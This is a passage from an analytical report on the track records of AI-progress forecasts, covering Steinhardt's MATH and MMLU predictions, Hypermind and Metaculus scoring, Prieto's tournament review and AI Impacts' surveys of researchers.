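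Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with a tool that didn't cap the width of distributions. The 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so a cap can't account for how low that forecast was.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts

After Minerva, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting MATH and MMLU for June 2023. He published the results in July 2022 as *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He expected slightly slower progress on MATH than Metaculus users did, and much faster progress on MMLU than the Hypermind forecasters did:

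| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

His reasoning on MATH combined both styles. On the argument side, he listed ways a laboratory could improve on Minerva and guessed the gain from each. The most promising was a better way to choose among many attempts. A smaller version of Minerva produced the right answer somewhere in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, 25 points more than it got right by majority voting. Adding up these gains, he thought a large organisation that tried would most likely improve by about 21 points, to 71%.

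He also counted past cases. Six language models had set broad new records since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, there is an 18% chance of a year without one. He estimated that important papers on mathematics appeared about 1.1 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of a year with none. A year without a record-setting model is probably more likely to lack an important mathematics paper too, and a new model's makers might not test it on MATH, so he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

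Then he extended the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and another year at that pace would have taken it to 85%. Scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which again gave 71%.

The agreement between the two methods is not very reassuring, because both relied on Steinhardt's list. He chose 60% of the old pace because the list made him think many easy improvements remained. Other benchmarks had sometimes slowed far more. At 40% of the old pace, the same calculation gives 64%, almost exactly Hypermind's median.

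He finally moved his median from 71% to 73% because Metaculus users were at 74%. That took him slightly further from the eventual result.

For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on past progress, because more research groups had worked on it and the record had risen more steadily. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 43.9% in 2020 without special training for the test, DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, and its successor Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022. He took 1.2 points a month as the base rate and assumed progress would continue at three-quarters of that pace, for a gain of 10.8 points.

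Instead of 67.5%, he started from about 74.2%, the score that a model with the strengths of both Chinchilla and Minerva would have had. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Nobody had built a model that combined the two, but he gave a 65% chance that someone would within the year. Extrapolating the trend from 74.2% gave 85%, while his list of further improvements gave only 79.2%.

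The trend came closer to the actual 86.4%, but only because an argument had raised its starting point. The same base rate applied to the official record gives 78.3%. Either method alone would have missed by seven or eight points, while combining them left an error of less than two.

Steinhardt reported in the following year's review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents both forecasts as underestimates, which is wrong for MATH.

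Two results near the middle of a forecaster's range are good but not very informative. Steinhardt's range on MATH was wide, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th of 90%, so many possible results would have looked reasonable. Two questions can be enough to show that a forecaster is badly overconfident, but not that a cautious one is well calibrated.

### Checking the reasons against the result

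The record of 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper in which OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 further on mathematical problems. Steinhardt went back to his list and estimated how much each item had contributed:

| Source of improvement | Gain he suggested in 2022, in points | Contribution he estimated in 2023, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many attempts | 8, perhaps up to 25 | none that counted |
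| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Better step-by-step working | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
| Better collection of web text | small | none identified |
| More general training text | not on his list | 2 |

Steinhardt's leading idea worked, but it didn't help his forecast. The OpenAI researchers found a better way to choose among attempts, which added about 10 points. They had trained it on data that the contest's rules excluded, so the question was settled by the lower score without it.

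By contrast, GPT-4 trained on less mathematical text than Minerva, with 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) relevant to mathematics against Minerva's 26 billion of technical material. Steinhardt had forgotten that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. His estimate of a one-point loss is uncertain, because OpenAI's smaller collection may have been cleaner, and GPT-4's general training may already have included plenty of mathematics.

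The fourth row of the table concerns written-out working. Steinhardt was right that it would improve but wrong about how. He had mostly been thinking of better ways to prompt a finished model, whereas the OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, written one step to a line. Their only aim was a tidy format that was easy to check, but similar training had raised another model's score on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt inferred that most of the unexplained gain came from this training.

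GPT-4 was probably larger than Minerva and probably had a better balance between its size and the amount of text it was trained on. He had listed both possibilities but doubted that either would happen within the year. He had not considered that larger models usually train on more text too, because his calculation assumed the same amount. He put the gain from the extra text at 2 points.

These estimates add up to 18 points, but the record rose by 19.3. They are also guesses that Steinhardt fitted to a total he already knew. OpenAI published too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to remove one improvement at a time and measure the difference. The 8 points for step-by-step working come from a different test and model.

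Even at face value, the estimates show that Steinhardt's reasoning was only partly right. The two improvements he had ranked as easiest added nothing to the official score, and all of the gain came from items lower on his list and one he had missed. His total was about right because these errors cancelled out. He called his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair, perhaps slightly generous.

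The forecast held up despite these errors because he had several separate routes to a higher score and assumed that only some would work. A forecast that depended entirely on more mathematical text would have failed. Arguments about AI progress seem more reliable when they rest on many possible improvements than when they depend on a single one.

For MMLU, Steinhardt had expected gains from general improvements to language models. GPT-4 set the record with five example questions and answers in its prompt and no special training. It didn't write out its reasoning, and it didn't look up information in outside documents, which Steinhardt had given a 20% chance. He concluded that he had identified the main cause and slightly underestimated its size.

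This result is also consistent with trend extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 11 kinds of model at 36 sizes and found that performance rose fairly smoothly, along an S-shaped curve, with the computing power used in training. Forecasts of computing power are therefore a promising basis for forecasting scores. The analysis proposes a method, but it came out in June 2023, three months after GPT-4, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast of that result.

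### A ranking that relied on a forecast

Steinhardt then ranked everyone who had forecast the two benchmarks. He put Metaculus users first, narrowly ahead of himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and last the Hypermind forecasters.

Metaculus, Hypermind and Steinhardt had all made forecasts for June 2023, so Steinhardt could compare these three with the results. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copied Hypermind's rules for which scores would count. The comparison should use Metaculus' forecasts from July 2022, because later ones could take GPT-4's score into account. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the last median before the 2023 question resolved was 86.6%, only 0.2 points from the result, but GPT-4's score had been public for months by then.

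Hypermind placed last entirely because of MMLU, where the result was far outside its forecasters' range. On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind's forecasters had beaten both him and Metaculus, because their range was narrower and still contained the result.

The XPT had asked only about 2024 and 2030, and neither year's results existed in August 2023, so Steinhardt used Metaculus users' latest forecasts for 2024 instead. From these he estimated the probability that the score would exceed each group's 95th percentile, which should be about 5% if the group's forecast is sound. The probability was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, 15% and 30% for the AI experts, and 7% for Steinhardt's own MATH forecast.

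This makes Metaculus both a judge and the winner of the contest. Steinhardt defended the choice because Metaculus users now had an extra year of information and had done well the year before. That is reasonable, but the method still favours anyone whose views resemble theirs, as Steinhardt's did.

Later results support Steinhardt's ranking of the experts above the superforecasters, since the experts did better on both benchmarks in the Forecasting Research Institute's scoring of the XPT. His ranking of himself above the experts is harder to confirm. His median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as theirs, and the difference in his favour was a 95th percentile of 97.5% against their 95%. In Barnett's separate Metaculus question, the best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8%, just inside both ranges, so his higher upper limit made no difference.

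*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws a broader lesson from the ranking, that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters went on underestimating progress. But the researchers were Steinhardt and people he had talked to informally in the first year, and Steinhardt and the XPT's experts in the second. The generalists were Hypermind's forecasters in the first year and the XPT's in the second. Steinhardt did improve between 2021 and 2022, but the rest of the comparison is between different people answering in different ways.

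### How the 2024 and 2025 questions ended

Metaculus lists 69.6% as the MATH result for June 2023 and no result for June 2024. Its 2025 question closed on 29 June 2025 with a median forecast of 97.2%. The question was scheduled to resolve in August, but Metaculus still listed it as unresolved that October.

One obstacle is that people disagree about which scores count. In August 2023, weeks after the second year's deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH objected that such a tool lets a system try a thousand answers and keep the one that works. Steinhardt's published rules did not mention calculators. Also, by 2025 the best reported scores, such as 97.3%, came from a subset of 500 problems.

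Barnett's question still allows a rough verdict, because a record score can't fall. If the same scores count, the answer for June 2025 is at least 94.8%. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 predicted 52%, which was more than 40 points too low. Metaculus users came much closer in July 2022, after Minerva, but their forecast of 88% for 2025 was also too low. The June 2024 result can't have been higher than 94.8% and may have been much lower, since OpenAI's o1, which scored about 95%, did not appear until that September.

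### Why Hypermind's forecasters fell behind

The published forecasts don't strongly support the idea that Steinhardt beat the generalists because he looked at the technology while they looked at past rates of progress. His most accurate method on MMLU was to extrapolate a trend from a better starting point, and on MATH his base-rate reasoning and his list of improvements gave the same number.

Knowledge of recent papers explains more. A forecaster had to know that two models released within about three months of each other were good at different subjects to see that accuracy on MMLU was in effect already 74.2%. A base-rate-driven forecaster with that information would have started from the same figure as Steinhardt. Hypermind's median of 72.5% was below that figure, and by October 2022 Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%.

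But this information was public before Hypermind stopped accepting forecasts on 14 August. Steinhardt had published his reasons almost a month earlier, along with a remark that Hypermind's figure for MMLU looked too low. Either Hypermind's forecasters didn't read him or they weren't persuaded. A participant also asked whether the Hypermind median still included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated. If it did, part of the gap reflects neglect rather than anyone's judgement.

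The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. But Samotsvety's forecasters were well paid and had also expected slow progress on MATH, and Steinhardt's group took an hour to make its far better 2022 forecasts. Steinhardt later said that the forecasters he got from Hypermind seemed either not to be especially good at AI questions or not to be trying hard enough, and that he didn't think all superforecasters were alike.

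The same participant suspected that forecasters who knew little about a question were pulled towards the current score, which Hypermind showed beside it. This fits MMLU, where their median for 2023 was only five points above the record. But on the altered pictures, forecasters expected a higher score than anyone achieved, so anchoring on the current score may have made some forecasts worse but can't explain all the errors.

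Metaculus users were also volunteers not selected for expertise in AI, and they also saw the scores to date, yet their medians in July 2022 were within about a point of Steinhardt's. Metaculus let them combine several curves into one forecast, so they could give some weight to a sudden jump without moving their whole estimate, an option Lifland had wanted on Hypermind.

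## Questions on the Metaculus forecasting platform

Metaculus users nearly matched Steinhardt's forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in July 2022, but those benchmarks were a small part of the site's AI questions. By July 2021 the site already listed 259 of them, on subjects from test scores to the price of graphics chips. Over the next two years, outside analysts and Metaculus itself scored the questions that had resolved.

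### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can register on Metaculus, enter a probability or a range, and revise it until the question closes. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. If five users forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the unweighted median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the user at 90% moved to 99%. If the three lowest forecasts were a year old and the other two were made this week, the weighted median could be 60%.

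For years the site also calculated a "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to users with good past scores and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100% (extremising) to correct for systematic biases in people's judgement. Over the whole site, this made little difference to accuracy. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. Metaculus dropped the weighted version in November 2024, but most analyses of the AI questions predate the change and report one or both predictions.

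### What the early reviews found

A July 2021 review covered 64 resolved AI questions, using the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Forty-one questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. But a general slowdown in AI would affect many of the questions at once, so the true probability is higher.

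*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews 23 questions. On the 16 numerical questions, eight results pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower. Only two results, both counts of research papers, fell within the middle half of the forecast, where about eight should have. The other seven questions asked when something would happen, and six of the events came earlier than the median forecast. This may not mean that forecasters underestimated progress, because late events had not happened yet and so could not be scored. Prieto describes the review as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, which is fair given the mixed results.

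An analysis in March 2023 was less kind to the site. It reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction on AI questions, against 0.126 for all questions, and observed that 0.237 is close to the 0.25 that anyone can earn by always saying 50%. Metaculus (2023) replied in May with a review of its own. It objected that the figure came from a small subset of its AI questions, and scored 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. The numerical scores are continuous ranked probability scores, with each question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

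| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (continuous ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or an even spread over the range | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. Each score is an average over the time the question was open, so a forecast that stood for two months counts twice as much as one that stood for one month.

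A perfectly calibrated forecaster can score as poorly as 0.207 when the questions are uncertain. Calibrated forecasts of 30% or 70% score 0.21 on average, while forecasts of 40% score 0.24 and forecasts of 10% score 0.09. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions on the assumption that the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. Metaculus noted that this doesn't prove the community was well calibrated, only that 64 questions are too few to rule it out.

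Always answering 50% is easy to beat, though. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on the site's main feed resolve "no". Someone who knew only that and answered 30% every time would score 0.21 on a set of questions with the same mix, almost the same as the community. The smaller sample from March 2023 had more "yes" answers, and a constant 30% would have scored about 0.24 there, again close to the community. So on yes-or-no AI questions the community did little better than a simple base rate, whereas the weighted prediction's 0.182 does suggest some skill.

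### Whether AI questions are harder

Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most. The site's record in March 2023 is at least compatible with this. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts made at different distances from the answer:

| Time before the answer | Community, all questions | Community, AI | Metaculus prediction, all questions | Metaculus prediction, AI | Number of AI questions |
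|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.087 | 0.128 | 46 |
| One month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.106 | 0.142 | 40 |
| Six months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 21 |
| One year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 13 |
| Three years | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.104 | 0.007 | 1 |

The community's score on AI was worse at every time horizon, and a year ahead it was no better than always saying 50%. But only 13 AI questions had forecasts from that far ahead. If forecasters gave one of the 13 a 10% chance and it happened, that question alone would add 0.06 to the average score. The last row covers only one question. Each row also covers a different set of questions, and those that stay open longest resolve "no" more often, which makes a low score easier to get.

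Six months and a year ahead, the weighted prediction, which gives more weight to users with good track records, scored about as well on AI questions as on everything else. This suggests that some users had useful information that the median user lacked, rather than that AI questions were hard for everyone. But its final forecasts scored worse on AI (0.128) than overall (0.087), which suggests that AI questions were hard even for users with good track records. There are too few questions to tell which explanation is right.

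### Benchmarks against papers, chips and share prices

Prieto's analysis comes closer to testing how people forecast AI, because its questions covered several kinds of progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus. Their deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away, and there was prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, all numerical. Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction at the time each question closed.

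For every question he found the percentile of the forecast at which the result fell, and he reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. A result at the 90th percentile therefore means that AI advanced much faster than expected. If the forecasts were sound, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and over all 69 questions a statistical test found no clear departure from that. The picture changed when he divided the questions by subject. Counting the results in his spreadsheet gives:

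| Subject | Questions | Faster than the forecast's middle half | Within the middle half | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Numbers of research papers | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Computing power and its price | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

If the forecasts were well calibrated, about a quarter of the results would fall in each outer column. All 15 results that came in faster than the middle half of the forecast range were benchmark scores. Prieto concluded that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing and publications. The bias on economic indicators was small enough to be due to chance.

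The 69 questions provide fewer than 69 independent pieces of evidence. The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indices, most of them at two or three dates, so a surprise on one benchmark often counts more than once. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress.

The benchmark errors were also small. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. That counted as a large surprise, at the 97th percentile of the forecast, only because the forecast was so narrow, with its middle half running from 57.3 to 57.6. Prieto's largest benchmark miss was about five points, on a test of labelling the parts of an image, while Hypermind's forecasters had missed by 38 points on MATH.

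His notes describe a common pattern in the misses. Forecasters expected almost no change from the COCO record at the time, and a paper beat it about a month after the question closed. On an index of image-classification scores, the forecast started close to the eventual result, then drifted down as months passed without news. Users seem to have taken the lack of news as a sign that progress had stopped, although researchers often publish in bursts around the big conferences.

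Some of the excess confidence may come from the formula behind Metaculus's weighted prediction. Metaculus found that this prediction did slightly worse than the plain community prediction on numerical AI questions. One of its researchers explained that the community was already overconfident on the questions where it scored worst, and that extremising added to the overconfidence. On the question about One Billion Word, a test of language models, a new record appeared just before the question closed. The weighted forecast peaked narrowly at that record, while the community's was more spread out.

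Forecasters also underestimated progress less on questions about later dates. The average benchmark result fell at the 77th percentile of the forecast for June 2021, the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023, when there was no sign of underestimation. On some of these tests, the records had stopped improving. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94 at all three dates, while the median forecast rose from 90.74 to 91.85. The record on WikiSQL, which tests whether a system can turn a question into a database query, stayed at 87.8 when forecasters expected 91.6. Researchers may have moved on to other tests. Several of the 2023 questions also excluded models trained on extra data, which could only lower the result.

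The crowd made the opposite mistake on research papers, overestimating how many would be posted. It expected 9,582 papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, and researchers posted 8,066. Prieto thinks forecasters expected exponential growth to continue when growth had slowed. They also overestimated the number of computer vision papers, with a two-year forecast of 44,676 against an actual total of 37,123.

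The computing questions are harder to interpret. Apart from a question about a video game whose record didn't change, the tournament's largest error was on graphics chips. Forecasters expected nearly three times as much performance per dollar in January 2022 as buyers got. Buyers got less because shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had raised prices, and Prieto regards both causes as temporary. Other questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

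The most relevant measure was the computation used in the largest training run. The median forecast was about 57,300 petaflop-days by February 2023, where one petaflop-day is a quadrillion calculations per second sustained for a day. The actual figure was 31,700, so the median was 81% too high, but the forecasts ranged widely and the result fell within the middle 50% of them.

### What the split implies for each style

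Prieto's notes suggest that the short-run benchmark errors came from expecting no change, which is only one base rate, and a poor one for a field where someone sets a new record every few months. Prieto looked at a chart of COCO scores over several years and saw nothing surprising in the result. Extending the trend would have worked better, and so would counting how often a record is broken within four months. The errors therefore don't show that base rates failed in general or that people with arguments for fast progress were better forecasters.

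On questions about papers, the forecasters had already extended the recent growth trend, and this misled them. A broader base rate, how long fast growth in a field usually lasts, would have been better. The same crowd relied too much on recent stability for one kind of question and too much on recent growth for the other. Base rates were available for both, but it was difficult to choose among them.

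A common argument for rapid AI progress is that companies will use more computing power, which will produce better scores. In this tournament, the crowd overestimated growth in computing power and, over the short run, underestimated growth in scores. An argument-driven forecaster who used this reasoning could therefore have forecast the scores well from a mistaken premise. Researchers may have found better methods and gotten more out of the computing power they had, or most of the computing questions may have measured the wrong computers. The two questions on training runs are too few to decide between these explanations.

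Prieto suggests that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it gets and its effects on the world lag behind. If he is right, argument-driven forecasters should do better on questions about benchmarks than on questions about consequences. The economic questions support this only slightly. The crowd predicted that Alphabet would be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023. It was worth $1.05 trillion, but a general fall in share prices explains much of the difference. Prieto also cautions that most of the 69 questions resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI has had far more attention since then, and the gap may have closed.

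### How good the tournament forecasts were

Metaculus reports a version of the log score that compares the probability a forecast placed near the result with what an even spread over the whole range would have placed there. Higher is better, and zero means the forecast did no better than the even spread. If the logarithm is in base 2, each extra point means twice as much probability near the result. The tournament's average was 0.70, or about 1.6 times the even spread, compared with 2.17, or about 4.5 times, for all the site's numerical questions. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread.

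A Metaculus researcher raised two objections in the comments under a forum copy of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). The first was that the comparison with 2.17 is unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers came, which is unusual on the site. The second was that 70% is less damning than it sounds. For example, a forecaster who knows the exact odds for the sum of two fair dice gives each outcome from 5 to 9 a higher probability than the even spread's one in eleven, and every other outcome a lower one. Those five outcomes come up two times in three, so this forecaster would beat the even spread only 67% of the time.

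Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the gap between a question's closing and its resolution grew, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The interval runs to 0.002 points a day in either direction. Over the 550 days between the shortest gaps and the longer ones, that comes to 1.1 points, which is more than the average score. Questions with more forecasters did not score better either, though every question had at least 25.

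An earlier series, from late 2019 and early 2020, drew a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. On its 11 resolved numerical questions they averaged 1.77, and their forecasts did not lean towards either fast or slow progress. On the 23 yes-or-no questions they were, if anything, too cautious. Prieto's estimate implies that events they called 70% likely happened about 85% of the time, but the margin of error only just includes perfect calibration. It is unclear whether the experts account for the higher score, because the questions were different and nobody scored the experts and the Metaculus regulars separately.

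### After 2023

Prieto expected forecasters to learn from the benchmark results and become more bullish, as he said he had. Metaculus then opened a question on whether its community would keep underestimating benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the average percentile at which new results would fall, where 50 would mean no bias.

Individual questions from later years are not much help. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. Only four people made forecasts. The median answer was July 2026, with the middle half running from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, five months after it opened and well before that range began.

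Much of the newer work on Metaculus is about whether AI systems can forecast as well as people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the site's professional forecasters beat the AI systems by a large margin in four quarterly tournaments and were still ahead of every individual system in May 2026. Those questions covered politics, sport and economics, so the result doesn't show who forecasts AI progress best. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that covered both AI benchmarks and real-world effects, but the respondents were not a Metaculus crowd.

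### Reading styles from a crowd

According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the site encourages users to explain their forecasts in the comments but scores only the forecasts. Many users never explain theirs. Nobody commented on the COCO question for June 2021, so Prieto could only guess why the crowd was so sure that nothing would change.

The median also hides differences in method. If ten users extend a trend and forecast 40, while eleven assume no change and forecast 20, the community prediction is 20. If two more trend-followers join, it becomes 40, even though no one has changed their reasoning. A crowd's record can therefore show which sorts of question it gets wrong and in which direction, but attributing the errors to a forecasting style means inferring the style from the numbers, as with the paper counts above.

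Researchers could run a better test with data that Metaculus already holds. Metaculus has each user's forecasts and their dates, and some users have written hundreds of comments. Readers could sort these comments by style, as they could the XPT's rationales, and compare the scores of the attached forecasts. The comparison would need to be limited to users who write comments, since they may differ from those who don't. It would be the most direct test available of the two styles on AI questions, and it would take little besides the readers' time.

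## Surveys of AI researchers and of people who follow AI closely

Survey organisers put their questions to a list of people, most of whom have never forecast for points or money, whereas Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and when to revise. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Most of its questions concern dates that are still decades off, so only a few of the answers can be checked. A smaller survey by the AI Digest asked people who follow AI closely to make forecasts for 2025, and the outcomes of ten of its eleven questions are now known.

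### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' central question is about "high-level machine intelligence", or human-level AI, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labour", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts combines the answers into a curve of rising probability and usually reports the year in which the curve reaches 50%:

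| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in its 2016 survey was 100 years, or 2116, for AI to be able to do every occupation. This figure doesn't belong in the table because it is a plain median of the answers, not a point on the combined curve.

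AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* contains the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

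AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have published less and less in those six venues. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are too late. Selection could also make the dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

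Published AI researchers are domain experts, but their answers in 2016 don't fit the label of argument-driven forecasters well. AI Impacts asked them about the "intelligence explosion", one of the main arguments for sudden progress. According to this argument, AI systems that can do AI research would set off very rapid further progress. 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct.

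### How the 2016 milestones turned out

AI Impacts also asked the 2016 respondents about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a song good enough for the top forty. Some respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any chose to try.

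Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked these forecasts six and a half years after the survey. He counted them as covering five and a half years, to allow for the year a laboratory would need. From the medians, he estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were (90% confidence interval: seven to fifteen). On average, the researchers' timing was about right. AI progressed faster than they had expected at generating text and writing code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots.

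The researchers' Brier score was 0.19. Levermore revised it to 0.21 in an edit to the post two days later, after a reader's comments changed his mind about two tasks, including playing the video game StarCraft. He also lengthened and shortened all the researchers' timelines to see whether they had tended to expect progress too late or too early. With the correction, their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

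Levermore then shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, which gave a much worse score of 0.31. He took this as a sign that researchers knew which areas of AI would advance first. But a random shuffle is a weak baseline, because it scores worse than giving every task the same probability. Someone who gave every task a 29% chance, the average implied by nine expected successes, would also have scored about 0.21. By this measure the researchers judged the overall pace well, but varying their forecasts from task to task barely improved their score.

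The scoring method may have hidden some of the researchers' skill, since Levermore rounded each probability down to the last one they had stated. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he scored their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although they would presumably have said about 25%.

The result also depends on a few judgments that could have gone either way. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts disagreed with Levermore about whether AI could yet write good Python code or sort very large lists efficiently. Another reader pointed out that some of the experts' successes came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only three months before Levermore's cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after his review, and he decided that counting it would break his criteria. A cut-off six months earlier would have made the researchers look too optimistic,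 and one a few months later might have made them look too cautious.

Other respondents instead gave the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore couldn't score those in 2023. The ten-year forecasts came due in 2026, so a second review could now cover them.

### Answers that depend on the question

AI Impacts splits its respondents because the form of a question affects the answer. Half of them name the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and the other half give the probability that it will happen by a given year. People with a settled view should give consistent answers to both forms. In 2016, the first group's median answer was a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years, while the second group put the chance within 40 years at 30%.

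Some of the narrow tasks show the same gap. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years, but those asked for the chance within ten years said 27.5%. Levermore found that asking for probabilities led to later forecasts on five of ten tasks, the same on three and earlier on two, so the effect was less consistent than AI Impacts had suggested.

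The difference had not gone away by 2023. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Researchers who named a year put a 50% chance of human-level AI 20 years away, while those who gave a probability put it 40 years away.

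The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to defend. A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in the 2024 survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says the reason for such a large difference is unclear.

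Adamczewski found that commentators have reported the earlier date far more often than the later one. He combined the two questions and took the median of the researchers' individual curves, whereas AI Impacts had averaged their probabilities. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also recommends showing how much researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

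The questions about catastrophe have produced steadier answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers in 2023 answered four versions of a question about human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median was 5% on most of them and 10% on one. The appeal of small round numbers may partly explain that consistency. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their own concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main one. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about everyday problems.

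The gaps between answers to differently worded questions are more useful than the dates for comparing forecasting styles. A researcher who had counted how long earlier technologies took, or had worked out an argument about larger models, should give much the same answer however the question is worded. Many respondents probably had done neither and were turning a general impression into a number on the spot, so they don't represent base-rate-driven or argument-driven forecasters well.

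### When the dates keep moving earlier

The expected date of human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. Nobody knows yet which date is right, but the direction of the changes may be evidence of how accurate the earlier forecasts were.

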